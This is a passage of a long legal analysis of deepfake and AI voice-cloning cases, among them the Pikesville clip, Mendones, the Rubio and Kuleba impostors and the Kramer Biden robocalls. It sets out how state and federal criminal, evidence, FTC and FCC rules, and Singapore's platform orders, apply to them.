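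Pennsylvania's digital forgery law requires intent to defraud or injure, or knowledge that one is helping someone else do so. The state promoted it mainly as a way to protect older people from voice-cloning scams, but intent to injure could also cover an attempt to destroy a principal's career. *Forged Faces, Real Liability*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the basic offence as a first-degree misdemeanour that becomes a felony when the purpose is fraud, coercion or theft. The state's description, quoted by InsureReinsure, also lists causing injury as grounds for the felony. Darien took no money from Eiswert with the clip, so the misdemeanour is the safer assumption.

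Maryland now has its own law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026), which both chambers passed unanimously and which took effect on 1 October 2026. It prohibits using AI or a deepfake, with fraudulent intent, to harm someone by impersonating or falsely depicting a person. It cannot be applied to Darien's case because the Constitution bars states from applying a new criminal law to earlier conduct.

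| State law | Intent required | Maximum penalty | Main exceptions and limits | Would it cover the Pikesville clip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, July 2025 | To defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or another unlawful purpose | 364 days in jail and $5,000 | Art, satire, news and other matters of public interest; platforms and carriers for other people's content | Yes, for distributing it |
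| New Jersey, April 2025 | To commit or further another offence, or knowledge that someone else will | Five years and $30,000 | People with legal authority to make the fake; no crime without a link to another offence | Yes, if prosecutors prove a link to harassment or a similar offence |
| Pennsylvania, September 2025 | To defraud or injure, or knowledge of helping someone else do so | Five years and $10,000 for the misdemeanour; seven years and $15,000 for the felony | Constitutionally protected activity and official police work; some affirmative defences | Probably, as a misdemeanour |
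| Maryland, October 2026 | Fraudulent intent and a purpose of causing harm | Five years and $10,000, or ten years and $15,000 with two or more victims | Harm means physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damage | Probably, if deceiving listeners is enough for fraudulent intent |

Maryland's law has the least certain wording, even though it grew out of this case. Its sponsor, Senator Katie Fry Hester, called Pikesville a "major wake-up call" in an interview with The Baltimore Banner. The better reading of "fraudulent intent" is that it covers deceiving people in order to hurt somebody, because the statute lists emotional distress as a form of harm. But a defendant could argue that it means trying to gain something, and that revenge does not qualify. The definition of a deepfake includes audio recordings but requires them to be "indistinguishable" from a real person, a term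 that the statute defines only for images. Prosecutors can avoid that problem in a voice-cloning case by charging the use of AI instead.

These offences punish only people who intend harm, so they don't cover everyone who spreads a false recording. They are limited in this way partly because a law against all false speech would be unconstitutional, as the litigation over election deepfakes shows. Maryland's attorney general advised that an earlier version of the state's bill would probably survive a challenge if it applied only to harmful falsehoods and did not cover parody.

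The new rights to sue are also uneven. Maryland lets victims seek a court order and "any other appropriate relief" from the person who committed the act, but not from an employer that believed the fake. Washington extended its right of publicity to forged digital likenesses in June 2026. The law provides a $3,000 penalty and compensation for mental suffering and humiliation, according to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026). But under the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026), it applies only to a likeness used in goods, advertising or fund-raising. Eiswert could not have used it, because the fake recording of his voice was not used for any of these purposes.

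### Whether Congress could override these laws

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have not displaced any of these offences. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the federal budget bill, but Congress removed it before passing the bill (Eisenstadt, 2025). The version that passed the House made an exception for laws carrying criminal penalties, so it probably would not have affected these offences. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the department would have to persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution overrides it.

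The proposals under discussion in 2026 have mainly concerned AI development. They should leave these offences in force, because all four states punish people for what they do with a fake and do not regulate how developers build models. The states' civil claims are more at risk if Congress passes the NO FAKES Act, whose new federal right might replace some overlapping state rights, depending on the final wording.

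### The fabricated witness in *Mendones*

A false recording can also mislead a court. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, self-represented plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show a witness supporting their case. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's voice was monotonous and disjointed, and that her face was blurred and repeated the same movements every few seconds. The judge could also compare the video with authentic evidence in which the real woman appeared.

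Kolakowski concluded that the video was a deepfake. On 9 September 2025 she dismissed the case and barred the plaintiffs from bringing it again. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI without proving it, and she refused in November. The ruling ended their whole claim, including any parts that might have been true. A lesser sanction, such as excluding the video, would have left them no worse off than if they had never submitted it, so it would have done little to deter others.

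As a trial court decision, *Mendones* does not bind other judges. It is also an easy case, because the fake was crude enough for a judge to recognise without an expert. The *DF26* study found that people often miss better fakes. A judge who relies on signs such as twitching faces will miss fakes made with better software.

### The low threshold for admitting a recording

American courts can let a jury hear a recording without proof that it is genuine. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. The jury then decides whether to believe it. California and Maryland use much the same test.

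A witness who knows a person's voice can meet this threshold by identifying it. A colleague who had worked with Eiswert for years could have honestly testified that the voice in the Pikesville clip was his. The jury could then have heard the clip unless the judge excluded it for another reason, such as unfair prejudice. Eiswert would have needed someone like Grigoras to explain why it was false. A school disciplinary hearing might have offered even less protection, because many do not follow the formal rules of evidence.

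A low threshold is reasonable because most recordings are genuine, and requiring an expert for each would make small cases unaffordable. That requirement would often hurt an employee with a phone recording of a manager's abuse more than it would hurt the manager. Courts have also long dealt with forgery, usually by leaving it to cross-examination and juries. A low threshold works less well when a witness is sincere but wrong, because cross-examination is better at exposing lies than the honest mistake of someone deceived by a clone.

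### Proposed changes to the federal rules

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered a new Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes. A party challenging an item of evidence would have to present enough evidence for a court to find that someone had fabricated it with generative AI. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee decided to keep this draft in reserve rather than publish it for comment, partly because courts had seen few deepfakes and seemed able to handle them under the existing rule.

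It did publish another proposal, Rule 707, in August 2025, with comments due by February 2026. The rule would cover evidence that a party openly presents as machine output, such as software's estimate of a vehicle's speed. If no expert testifies about the output, the court would have to apply the reliability standards it uses for expert testimony. Although people sometimes call Rule 707 a deepfake rule, it would not cover a video that someone falsely presents as an ordinary recording. Neither proposal was in force in December 2026, and on the usual timetable Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

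The draft Rule 901(c) would probably not have changed the result in *Mendones*, where the judge identified the fake herself. It could have mattered to Eiswert if a party had offered the clip against him in federal court, because the union's expert report should have been enough to make that party prove the clip was authentic. A person who could not afford such a report might never be able to require that proof. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they submit it. That duty shifts some of the work of checking a recording to the side offering it, but it would not have applied to the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who had no lawyer.

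### When someone calls a genuine recording fake

Making recordings easier to challenge also helps people escape responsibility for real ones. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the plaintiffs wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that he had made the statements, arguing in 2023 that Musk, being famous, was often the subject of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person disown what they had said in public, and she tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

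Merely suggesting that a recording might be fake should therefore not be enough to exclude it. The draft Rule 901(c) would require evidence of fabrication, which Tesla's general point about famous people did not provide. Such evidence might include an expert's findings, an impossible date in the file's metadata or proof that the speaker was somewhere else. Jurors who hear the suggestion could still give it too much weight, especially as listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* often mistook genuine voices for fakes.

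Employers have to decide how to respond to a recording before a court can help them. Eiswert was telling the truth when he said on 17 January 2024 that AI had produced the clip, but a guilty principal might have said the same, so the school system could not have relied on his denial alone. It could have kept him on paid leave, secured the original email and asked the teachers where the file came from, then reconsidered when the union's report arrived. The same steps would protect an employee who had made a genuine recording of a racist manager, because the manager could not dismiss it as a deepfake without evidence.

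## Messages and calls that imitate senior officials

Police traced the Pikesville recording to one of the principal's colleagues, but nobody has publicly identified the person who used AI-generated messages to imitate the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, in the summer of 2025. The impostor contacted foreign ministers and American politicians, and does not seem to have asked for money. Federal law on posing as an official is much older than AI and covers this conduct fairly well, but its main offence applies only to imitations of federal officials.

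### The false Rubio

In mid-June 2025 an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*, the impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two of them and sent one a text inviting them to talk there. The department thought the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts".

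The attempt to impersonate Marco Rubio failed. Lee (2025) reports in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* that one official called the hoaxes "not very sophisticated". The department still warned every embassy and consulate, because if the impostor got into a target's accounts, information shared with that person could leak. The department was investigating in July 2025, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone since.

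Someone imitated Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, in calls and texts to elected officials and business executives. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts in Wiles's personal phone. Some of those who received calls heard a voice that sounded like hers and may have been AI-generated. The calls did not come from her number.

### The false Kuleba

An impostor deceived Senator Ben Cardin on live video. Cardin then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and on 19 September 2024 his office received an email in the name of Dmytro Kuleba asking for a Zoom call, according to Cluley's *Deepfake Ukrainian diplomat targeted US senator on Zoom call* (2024). *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) notes that Kuleba had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month.

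Two Senate aides said the caller's face and voice matched Kuleba's, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024). The caller asked about the coming US election and whether Senator Cardin supported providing long-range missiles for the war in Ukraine. The election questions seemed out of character, so Cardin became suspicious and ended the call. Many people in Washington knew Kuleba and his mannerisms, which may have made him harder to imitate than a minister Cardin had never met.

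Cardin's office reported the call to the authorities, who opened an investigation. The Senate's security office thought the caller was "likely trying to bait the senator into commenting on a political candidate". Kuleba said he was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were responsible. Earlier that year David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary, had taken a video call from someone posing as a former Ukrainian president.

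### What impostors ask for

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been imitating senior US officials by text and AI-generated voice message since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The impostors built rapport, then sent a malicious link that they claimed would move the conversation to another messaging service. They could use the contacts from each stolen account for further imitations.

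In December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dated the activity back to at least 2023 and added members of Congress and senior state officials to the list of people imitated. The impostors might ask about trade negotiations, offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. They also asked for authentication codes, copies of passports, wire transfers and introductions to other people.

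The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes a method in which someone posing as an official or journalist sends a link to a genuine permission screen. If the target clicks "approve", the impostor's application can read and send the target's email without a password. Changing the password does not end this access, so the target has to revoke the permission.

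Ordinary scams that impersonate officials are far more common. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about people posing as police or government officials, with losses of more than $1.6 billion (*Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes*, 2026). Most of the callers accused the victim of a crime. Some used AI to look like officials on video calls, but the FBI did not count these cases separately, so the total is a poor measure of losses to deepfakes.

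### Pretending to be a federal officer

The main federal offence is section 912 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which carries up to three years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant falsely pretended to be an officer or employee acting under the authority of the United States. They must also prove that the defendant either acted in that role or demanded or obtained something of value while pretending, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *False Impersonation of Federal Officer or Employee*.

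A secretary of state is clearly a federal officer, and members of Congress also count as federal officers. In *Lamar v. United States* (1916), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Wall Street speculator who had posed as a congressman on the telephone. The offence would have been the same if he had used a clone of the congressman's voice.

Section 912 can apply even if the impersonated official does not exist. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Barnow* (1915) that a person could commit the offence by claiming a federal job the government had never created. Section 912 is therefore broader in this respect than aggravated identity theft, which requires a real victim. It could apply to the hackers who posed as a fictitious State Department official to get into Gmail accounts, in a separate campaign that began in April 2025.

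"Acting as such" means doing something in the pretended role to make another person behave differently. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Jeremy Wade* (2020), a man wearing a badge and a gun visited a woman he knew from high school and claimed to be a drug enforcement agent looking for a suspect. About a week later, he left a business card in her mailbox with a false title and an official-looking email address. In a handwritten note on the back, he asked her to contact him if she remembered anything about the suspect or wanted to go out with him.

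Wade argued that leaving the card merely repeated the pretence. The court disagreed, because the note also asked for information and prompted her to make contact. The Rubio messages were similar in that the display name was the pretence and the invitation to talk on Signal was an attempt to make someone respond to it. A defendant could argue that an invitation to chat is less official than a question about a suspect, so a voicemail that mentioned government business would give prosecutors a stronger case.

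Wade also argued that he was a "hopeless romantic" rather than a criminal. The court held that his motive was irrelevant and that prosecutors did not have to prove a separate intent to defraud. Someone who imitated Rubio as a prank could expect the same ruling. However, the offence does not cover boasting alone. It requires an act aimed at changing someone's behaviour, and the court said this requirement keeps the law within the First Amendment.

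### A call that only seeks information

Suppose a caller using Rubio's cloned voice asks a governor whether the state plans to send National Guard troops to the border next month. The governor answers but sends no money. Wire fraud would be a difficult charge because a government's unannounced plans are probably not property. A charge under Section 912 is more promising because information can be a "thing of value".

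The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sheker* (1980). James Sheker walked into an appliance shop in Redding, California, posing as a tax agent, and asked for the home address of a former employee who was a witness against him in a state prosecution. Sheker argued that the statute covered only things with commercial value, while the government said it covered anything of value to the defendant.

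The court rejected both positions. It held that the witness's location qualified because it mattered to other people as well as to Sheker. The witness wanted it kept from him, and the justice system had an interest in the witness's safety. The court also listed state secrets and information obtained for political advantage as examples. Under that reasoning, the governor's troop plans easily qualify, but the governor's favourite football team probably does not. Prosecutors could still argue that the caller had acted as the secretary of state by asking about the team.

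The governor's refusal to answer would be a weak defence for whoever left the Rubio voicemails, because demanding something of value is enough for liability. An older appeals court decision treated the victim's reliance on the lie as essential, but the Justice Department's *False Personation*, an archived manual for prosecutors, rejects that reading.

Location is a more serious difficulty. If the caller and the foreign minister were both outside the United States, a defendant could invoke the presumption that American statutes apply only within the country. Prosecutors could answer with *United States v. Bowman* (1922), in which the Supreme Court allowed some laws that protect the government itself to apply abroad. Much of this argument does not apply to the approach to the governor if the governor was in the United States.

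### Why the Kuleba call fits no impersonation offence

Section 912 does not cover the call to Cardin, because Kuleba had never been an American official. Section 915 applies to people who pose as foreign officials and carries up to ten years in prison, more than three times the maximum for impersonating a US cabinet member.

But the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires the person to pretend to be a diplomat, consul or other official "duly accredited as such to the United States". Accreditation is the formal acceptance of a representative sent by a foreign government, such as an ambassador. A foreign minister normally runs the ministry at home and has no such status. Kuleba had also left that post by the time of the call, so the charge would probably fail whatever the caller wanted.

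If the impostor had posed as Ukraine's ambassador in Washington, prosecutors would still have had to prove "intent to defraud" under section 915. Congress removed those words from section 912 in 1948 but kept them in section 915. In *United States v. Lepowitch* (1943), a case about false FBI agents, the Supreme Court had interpreted them to cover any attempt to change someone's course of action by deceit. Baiting a senator into commenting on a candidate could meet that test. The defence would argue that Congress kept the words in section 915 to require more than that.

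The section better fits frauds against immigrants and international students. Some callers pose as diplomats based in the United States and threaten to cancel the victim's passport. The FBI received 1,809 complaints about these callers and others posing as foreign police, with losses of more than $140 million, or about $77,000 per complaint. A caller who claims to be a consul and demands money has probably committed the offence, whether or not the caller uses a deepfake.

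### The FTC's rule on impersonating government and business

The FTC can act against some impostors without a criminal case. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), which took effect on 1 April 2024, prohibits "materially and falsely" posing as a government body, a business or an officer of either, as well as falsely claiming their endorsement. The FTC gives the deceptive use of a government seal as one example.

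The FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* covers state, local and tribal government as well as federal agencies, so it covers impersonation of a sheriff, while section 912 does not. However, the rule applies only to conduct in or affecting commerce, and it treats a lie as material only if it is likely to affect someone's choices or conduct regarding "goods or services". An impersonator's questions to a foreign minister about a ceasefire do not meet that definition.

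This kind of deception was already unlawful before the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series* points out, but the rule adds remedies. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual method of recovering consumers' money in federal court, and a breach of the rule gives the agency another way to do so. The FTC can also seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, the same maximum as under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, if the impostor knew or should have known that the conduct was prohibited. Victims cannot sue under the rule themselves.

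The FTC says it brought five cases in the rule's first year and shut down 13 websites that were impersonating it. By 2026 it counted a dozen cases and more than $70 million in redress for consumers. Reported losses to business and government impersonation were $2.95 billion in 2024, so the redress from two years of enforcement equaled about 2% of one year's losses.

The 2025 cases that the FTC highlighted concerned companies accused of selling tax help, health insurance, money-making schemes and debt relief. These companies need customers and bank accounts, which makes them easier to find than someone sending messages from a Signal account. The rule also does not cover tool providers, although the FTC has proposed extending it to them.

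The table applies the three federal provisions to several imitations. Other laws, such as wire fraud, may cover the ones that involve money.

| Imitation | Section 912 | Section 915 | FTC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state invites a foreign minister to talk on Signal | Probably | No | No |
| Former foreign minister questions a senator about an election | No | No | No |
| Consul demands a fee to stop the cancellation of a passport | No | Yes | Probably |
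| Sheriff demands payment to cancel an arrest warrant | No | No | Arguably, although nothing is for sale |
| Governor asks a mayor about unannounced plans | No | No | No |
| Messaging app's support team asks for a user's recovery key | No | No | Probably, as impersonation of a business |

### Bills on AI impersonation of officials

In May 2025 the House was considering a bill to increase penalties for AI impersonation, according to NTD's *Malicious Actors Using AI to Impersonate Voices of Senior US Officials* (2025). In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would create a separate offence of using AI to impersonate a federal official, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison and a $1 million fine.

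Section 912 already allows three years in prison and, under general sentencing rules, a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual. The new offence would therefore mainly increase the fine. It would not help governors or sheriffs, and investigators would still have to find the impostor. Like the DEFIANCE Act, the bill will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

### Singapore's order to Meta

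Singapore has instead placed duties on the platform that carries the impersonation. In September 2025 its police ordered Meta to act against Facebook adverts, accounts and pages that imitated government officeholders. The order required measures such as stronger facial recognition and faster review of reports from users in Singapore. It was the first such order under the Online Criminal Harms Act, a 2023 law that lets the authorities require online services to act against scams.

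Meta had until the end of that month to comply. A company that disobeys such an order without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$1 million, about US$780,000, and up to S$100,000 for each day it continues to disobey after conviction. The S$1 million maximum is small for a company of Meta's size, so the daily fine is the more serious threat. Meta said that its policies already banned such impersonation and that it used facial recognition to detect it.

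The government had reason to act quickly, as police recorded 1,762 scams by people posing as officials in the first half of 2025, almost three times as many as a year earlier. Losses in those six months came to S$126.5 million. Not all the scams began on Facebook, and many involved ordinary phone calls, so even full compliance by Meta would have prevented only some of them.

Singapore extended the approach to messaging in November 2025. It ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts on iMessage and Google Messages from using names that imitate "gov.sg" or other government senders, or to filter out messages from accounts that do. They also had to hide an unknown sender's profile name or display it less prominently than the phone number. Both companies said they would comply.

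No American agency has an equivalent general power over impersonation accounts. The 48-hour removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, and a broader law would have to leave room for parody and political criticism. A rule limited to display names that imitate government addresses would restrict less speech than one that required platforms to judge the content of videos, and it would have applied to an account called marco.rubio@state.gov.

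### State and local officials

Scammers cloned a sheriff's voice in October 2026, according to *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026). Federal prosecutors could charge such a caller with wire fraud if the caller sought money, but they could not use section 912. If the caller wanted only information, the case would normally depend on state law.

Most states have their own offences for impersonating police officers or other public servants, but the wording varies. Texas makes it a felony to pose as a public servant in order to make someone submit to the pretended authority or rely on a pretended official act. This clearly covers someone who poses as a sheriff and threatens an arrest, but it may not cover a caller who poses as the governor and discusses next year's budget with a mayor, because the caller might not claim any authority over the mayor.

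Candidates have less protection because many hold no office. Before the 2026 midterms, the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voters' data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). Section 912 could cover a call that cloned a sitting senator's voice to ask for a donation, if the caller used the office to get it, but not the same call in the voice of a challenger who holds no office.

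### Foreign services and anonymous accounts

Some impostors work for foreign governments. In March 2026 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) that Russian intelligence services had got into thousands of messaging accounts. By June the hackers were posing as automated support accounts and asking users for the keys to their message backups, according to the agencies' *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). They got in without breaking the encryption, because users who believed the messages gave them access.

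Getting into someone's account in this way can violate federal computer crime law, but prosecutors are unlikely to bring a defendant to court. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and indicting an intelligence officer serves mainly to expose the operation and discourage the officer from travelling. Public accounts of the Rubio case name no government, and investigators would need to know who was responsible before choosing between an indictment, sanctions and a diplomatic protest.

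Identifying an ordinary criminal can be just as hard. The FBI says impostors who send texts typically use software to generate phone numbers that are not tied to a particular phone or subscriber. A court order to a telephone carrier may then lead only to another online service, possibly in a country that does not cooperate.

Encrypted apps hold little data that would help investigators. Signal has said in response to past subpoenas that it could provide only the dates when an account was created and last connected to the service. The State Department already knew roughly when the account impersonating Rubio was opened. Investigators would have to get the voicemails from the recipients, who included foreign ministers whom an American court could not easily compel to hand over their phones.

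Signal also encrypts profile names, so it cannot search its servers for accounts that imitate officials the way Meta can search Facebook. But the app on the recipient's phone can read the name, and it could warn about any unknown sender whose name ends in ".gov" without Signal reading anyone's messages. The warning would not catch an impostor who used the display name "Marco" and relied on an imitated voice.

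## The cloned voice of President Biden in a 2024 telephone campaign

Investigators could expect to learn little from Signal about whoever imitated Rubio, but ordinary phone calls are easier to trace. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received calls that used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to discourage Democrats from voting. Within 16 days, authorities had identified companies that carried the calls. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the calls, later admitted his role. A jury acquitted him of every criminal charge, but he owes $6 million to the federal government and $22,500 to three voters.

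### From a $150 recording to 9,581 calls

Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. On a Saturday morning he emailed it to a New Orleans magician, who used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions little more than an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services in the United States.

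The cloned voice told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Kramer also chose the number shown on caller ID, which belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. He found it in the campaign's public filings and told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local call.

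He hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. It placed 9,581 calls that Sunday evening with equipment from Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Lingo Telecom, a Texas carrier, put 3,978 of them onto the public network. Sullivan was out at dinner when strangers began calling her back, and she spent the rest of the evening and all the next day correcting the message.

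*New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer testified he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI and called the stunt "my one good deed this year". His behaviour at the time does not fit that account well. He sent the magician a news story about the calls with the message "shhhhhhh", and he admitted responsibility only after the magician spoke to the press a month later.

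### Four proceedings and what each has produced

| Proceeding | Law | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire's prosecution of Kramer | State offences of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 charges, June 2025 | None due |
| FCC action against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million penalty, September 2024 | Kramer refuses to pay |
| FCC action against Lingo | Rules on verifying caller numbers | $1 million settlement, August 2024 | Due in four instalments |
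| Suit by voters and the League of Women Voters | Voting Rights Act, telephone law and two state election laws | $22,500 judgment against Kramer, November 2025; settlement with the two calling companies | Kramer refuses to pay; the companies' settlement included no damages |

Kramer told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC. No payment or collection lawsuit has been publicly reported since. The FCC cannot seize his assets itself, so the Justice Department would have to sue. It did so after the FCC fined Scott Rhodes $9,918,000 in January 2021 for making thousands of calls with falsified numbers. The department sued Rhodes eight months later and eventually won a judgment, according to its *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction*. The government generally has five years to sue for a penalty, so it still has time to pursue Kramer.

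*Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes Lingo's instalments. Public reports do not confirm that the company has paid all four.

### Why the criminal case failed

Kramer faced 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each with a maximum of seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. He did not deny arranging the calls, but his lawyers argued that the offences did not cover them.

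The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar, but the state voted early anyway. Kramer's lawyers called the primary a meaningless straw poll and argued that the voter suppression law did not apply to it. They also said that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary. Biden won through write-in votes.

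Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them. The impersonation charge had an obvious weakness because the law protects "candidates", so a defendant can dispute whether the person impersonated was one, even when every listener recognises the voice. Section 912, the federal offence of posing as a federal officer, avoids that problem because a president is plainly an officer, but federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged Kramer with it.

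The acquittal did not protect Kramer from the voters' suit. In its *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire explained that the voters relied on different statutes and had to meet a lower standard of proof. Kramer also sent no substantive answer to the FCC and never appeared in the civil case, so neither the FCC nor the court tested the arguments that may have won his trial.

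### The penalty for a falsified number

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying Sullivan's number as the caller's, not for cloning Biden's voice. Causing a false or misleading caller number to appear is known as spoofing. The Truth in Caller ID Act prohibits it when done knowingly and with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

The recording still mattered as evidence of intent. The FCC found that Kramer meant to deceive voters about who was speaking and about their right to vote in two elections in one year. It also found that he meant to harm Sullivan, because he expected recipients to call her. But Kramer would have violated the Act just as clearly if a human impressionist had read the same script, and he would have complied with it if he had sent even a perfect clone from his own number.

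The FCC checked a sample of 3,000 calls. It doubled its usual penalty of $1,000 per spoofed call because the conduct was intentional, harmful and egregious. The law allowed up to $14,067 per call.

### What Lingo vouched for

American carriers have to attach a digital signature to internet-based calls, with a rating that shows other carriers how far they can trust the number. An "A" means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A "B" means it knows the customer but has not verified that right, and a "C" means it has no relationship with whoever started the call.

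Lingo gave 3,978 of Kramer's calls an "A" attestation. Its customer was Life Corporation, not Kramer, and Life had certified that it would identify its own clients and check their numbers. Lingo had done business with Life for 16 years and made no further checks, according to the FCC's *Order* (2024) approving the settlement. The FCC had first proposed a $2 million penalty.

In an FCC statement, one commissioner warned against "rulemaking through enforcement" and noted that Lingo had taken steps to verify calls but had allegedly chosen the wrong grade. The concern is fair, because a carrier should be able to learn a rule before it is penalized for breaking it. Still, if a carrier can give the top grade on a customer's word alone, the grade does little to verify the caller. In a separate FCC statement (2024), another commissioner said the matter touched on deepfakes but was "fundamentally"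 about the verification system.

### The voters who were not fooled

Three voters sued with the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting. All three had realised the call was fake and had voted. That did not defeat their claim, because the Voting Rights Act also prohibits attempts to intimidate or coerce voters.

The court awarded each of them $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under the two state election laws, then tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The state laws require recorded political messages to identify who is behind them and prohibit lying about where a political call comes from. One of these laws covers calls with information about any candidate or party, so the claim did not depend on whether Biden was formally running.

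The judgment also bars Kramer from making similar calls anywhere in the country. It is a weak precedent, although the League of Women Voters called it a "critical" one. Kramer conceded the facts by never appearing, and the court only assumed that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which other courts disagree. It is also debatable whether the call intimidated anyone, since it contained no explicit threat. The judge had, however, considered that question earlier, when the calling companies moved to dismiss the case, and had found the voters' theory plausible.

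The settlement with Life and Voice Broadcasting may do more to prevent another such call. The court's *Consent Judgment* (2025) requires clients to sign a statement for each caller number and an employee to listen to every recording before the calls go out. If the employee finds a falsified number or an intimidating message, the companies must drop the client and alert the authorities. The voters dismissed their claims against Lingo separately.

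### When an AI voice counts as artificial

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally prohibits calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed to them. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after Kramer's calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

The ruling was less important to Kramer's case than many accounts suggest. His message was a recording, so the Act already covered it, and Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse him or Lingo of breaking the Act. The ruling matters more for software that composes its speech during the call, because a company could otherwise argue that such a voice is neither prerecorded nor, if it sounds human enough, artificial.

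Under the ruling, a campaign may use an AI voice, including a cloned one, to call people who have consented. Without consent, the call is usually unlawful even if the voice imitates nobody. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 for a knowing violation, and state attorneys general can also sue. But since the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* in 2025, trial judges no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a defendant can ask a court to reject the ruling.

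The FCC could also loosen the rule. In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked it for permission to make political calls with AI voices to mobile phones without the recipients' consent. The group's president said political speech deserved the same treatment as calls about package deliveries and doctors' appointments (Shepardson, 2026, *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*). Consumer and civil rights groups objected. In October an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

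### Election deepfake laws in 31 states

Most states that regulate election deepfakes passed their laws in 2024 or later. *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 31 such states by June 2026. Of these, 28 required disclosure and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibited certain fakes even with a label. Ryan's July count of 33 states with laws on political deepfakes is higher, perhaps because Ryan classifies some laws differently.

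Louisiana and Maryland would have treated Kramer's calls differently. Since May 2026, Louisiana has required a disclosure at the start of any campaign call that uses AI to reproduce a public figure's voice. The fine for a first violation is up to $2,500. A disclosure would have exposed Kramer's deception, so he would presumably have left it out and risked the fine.

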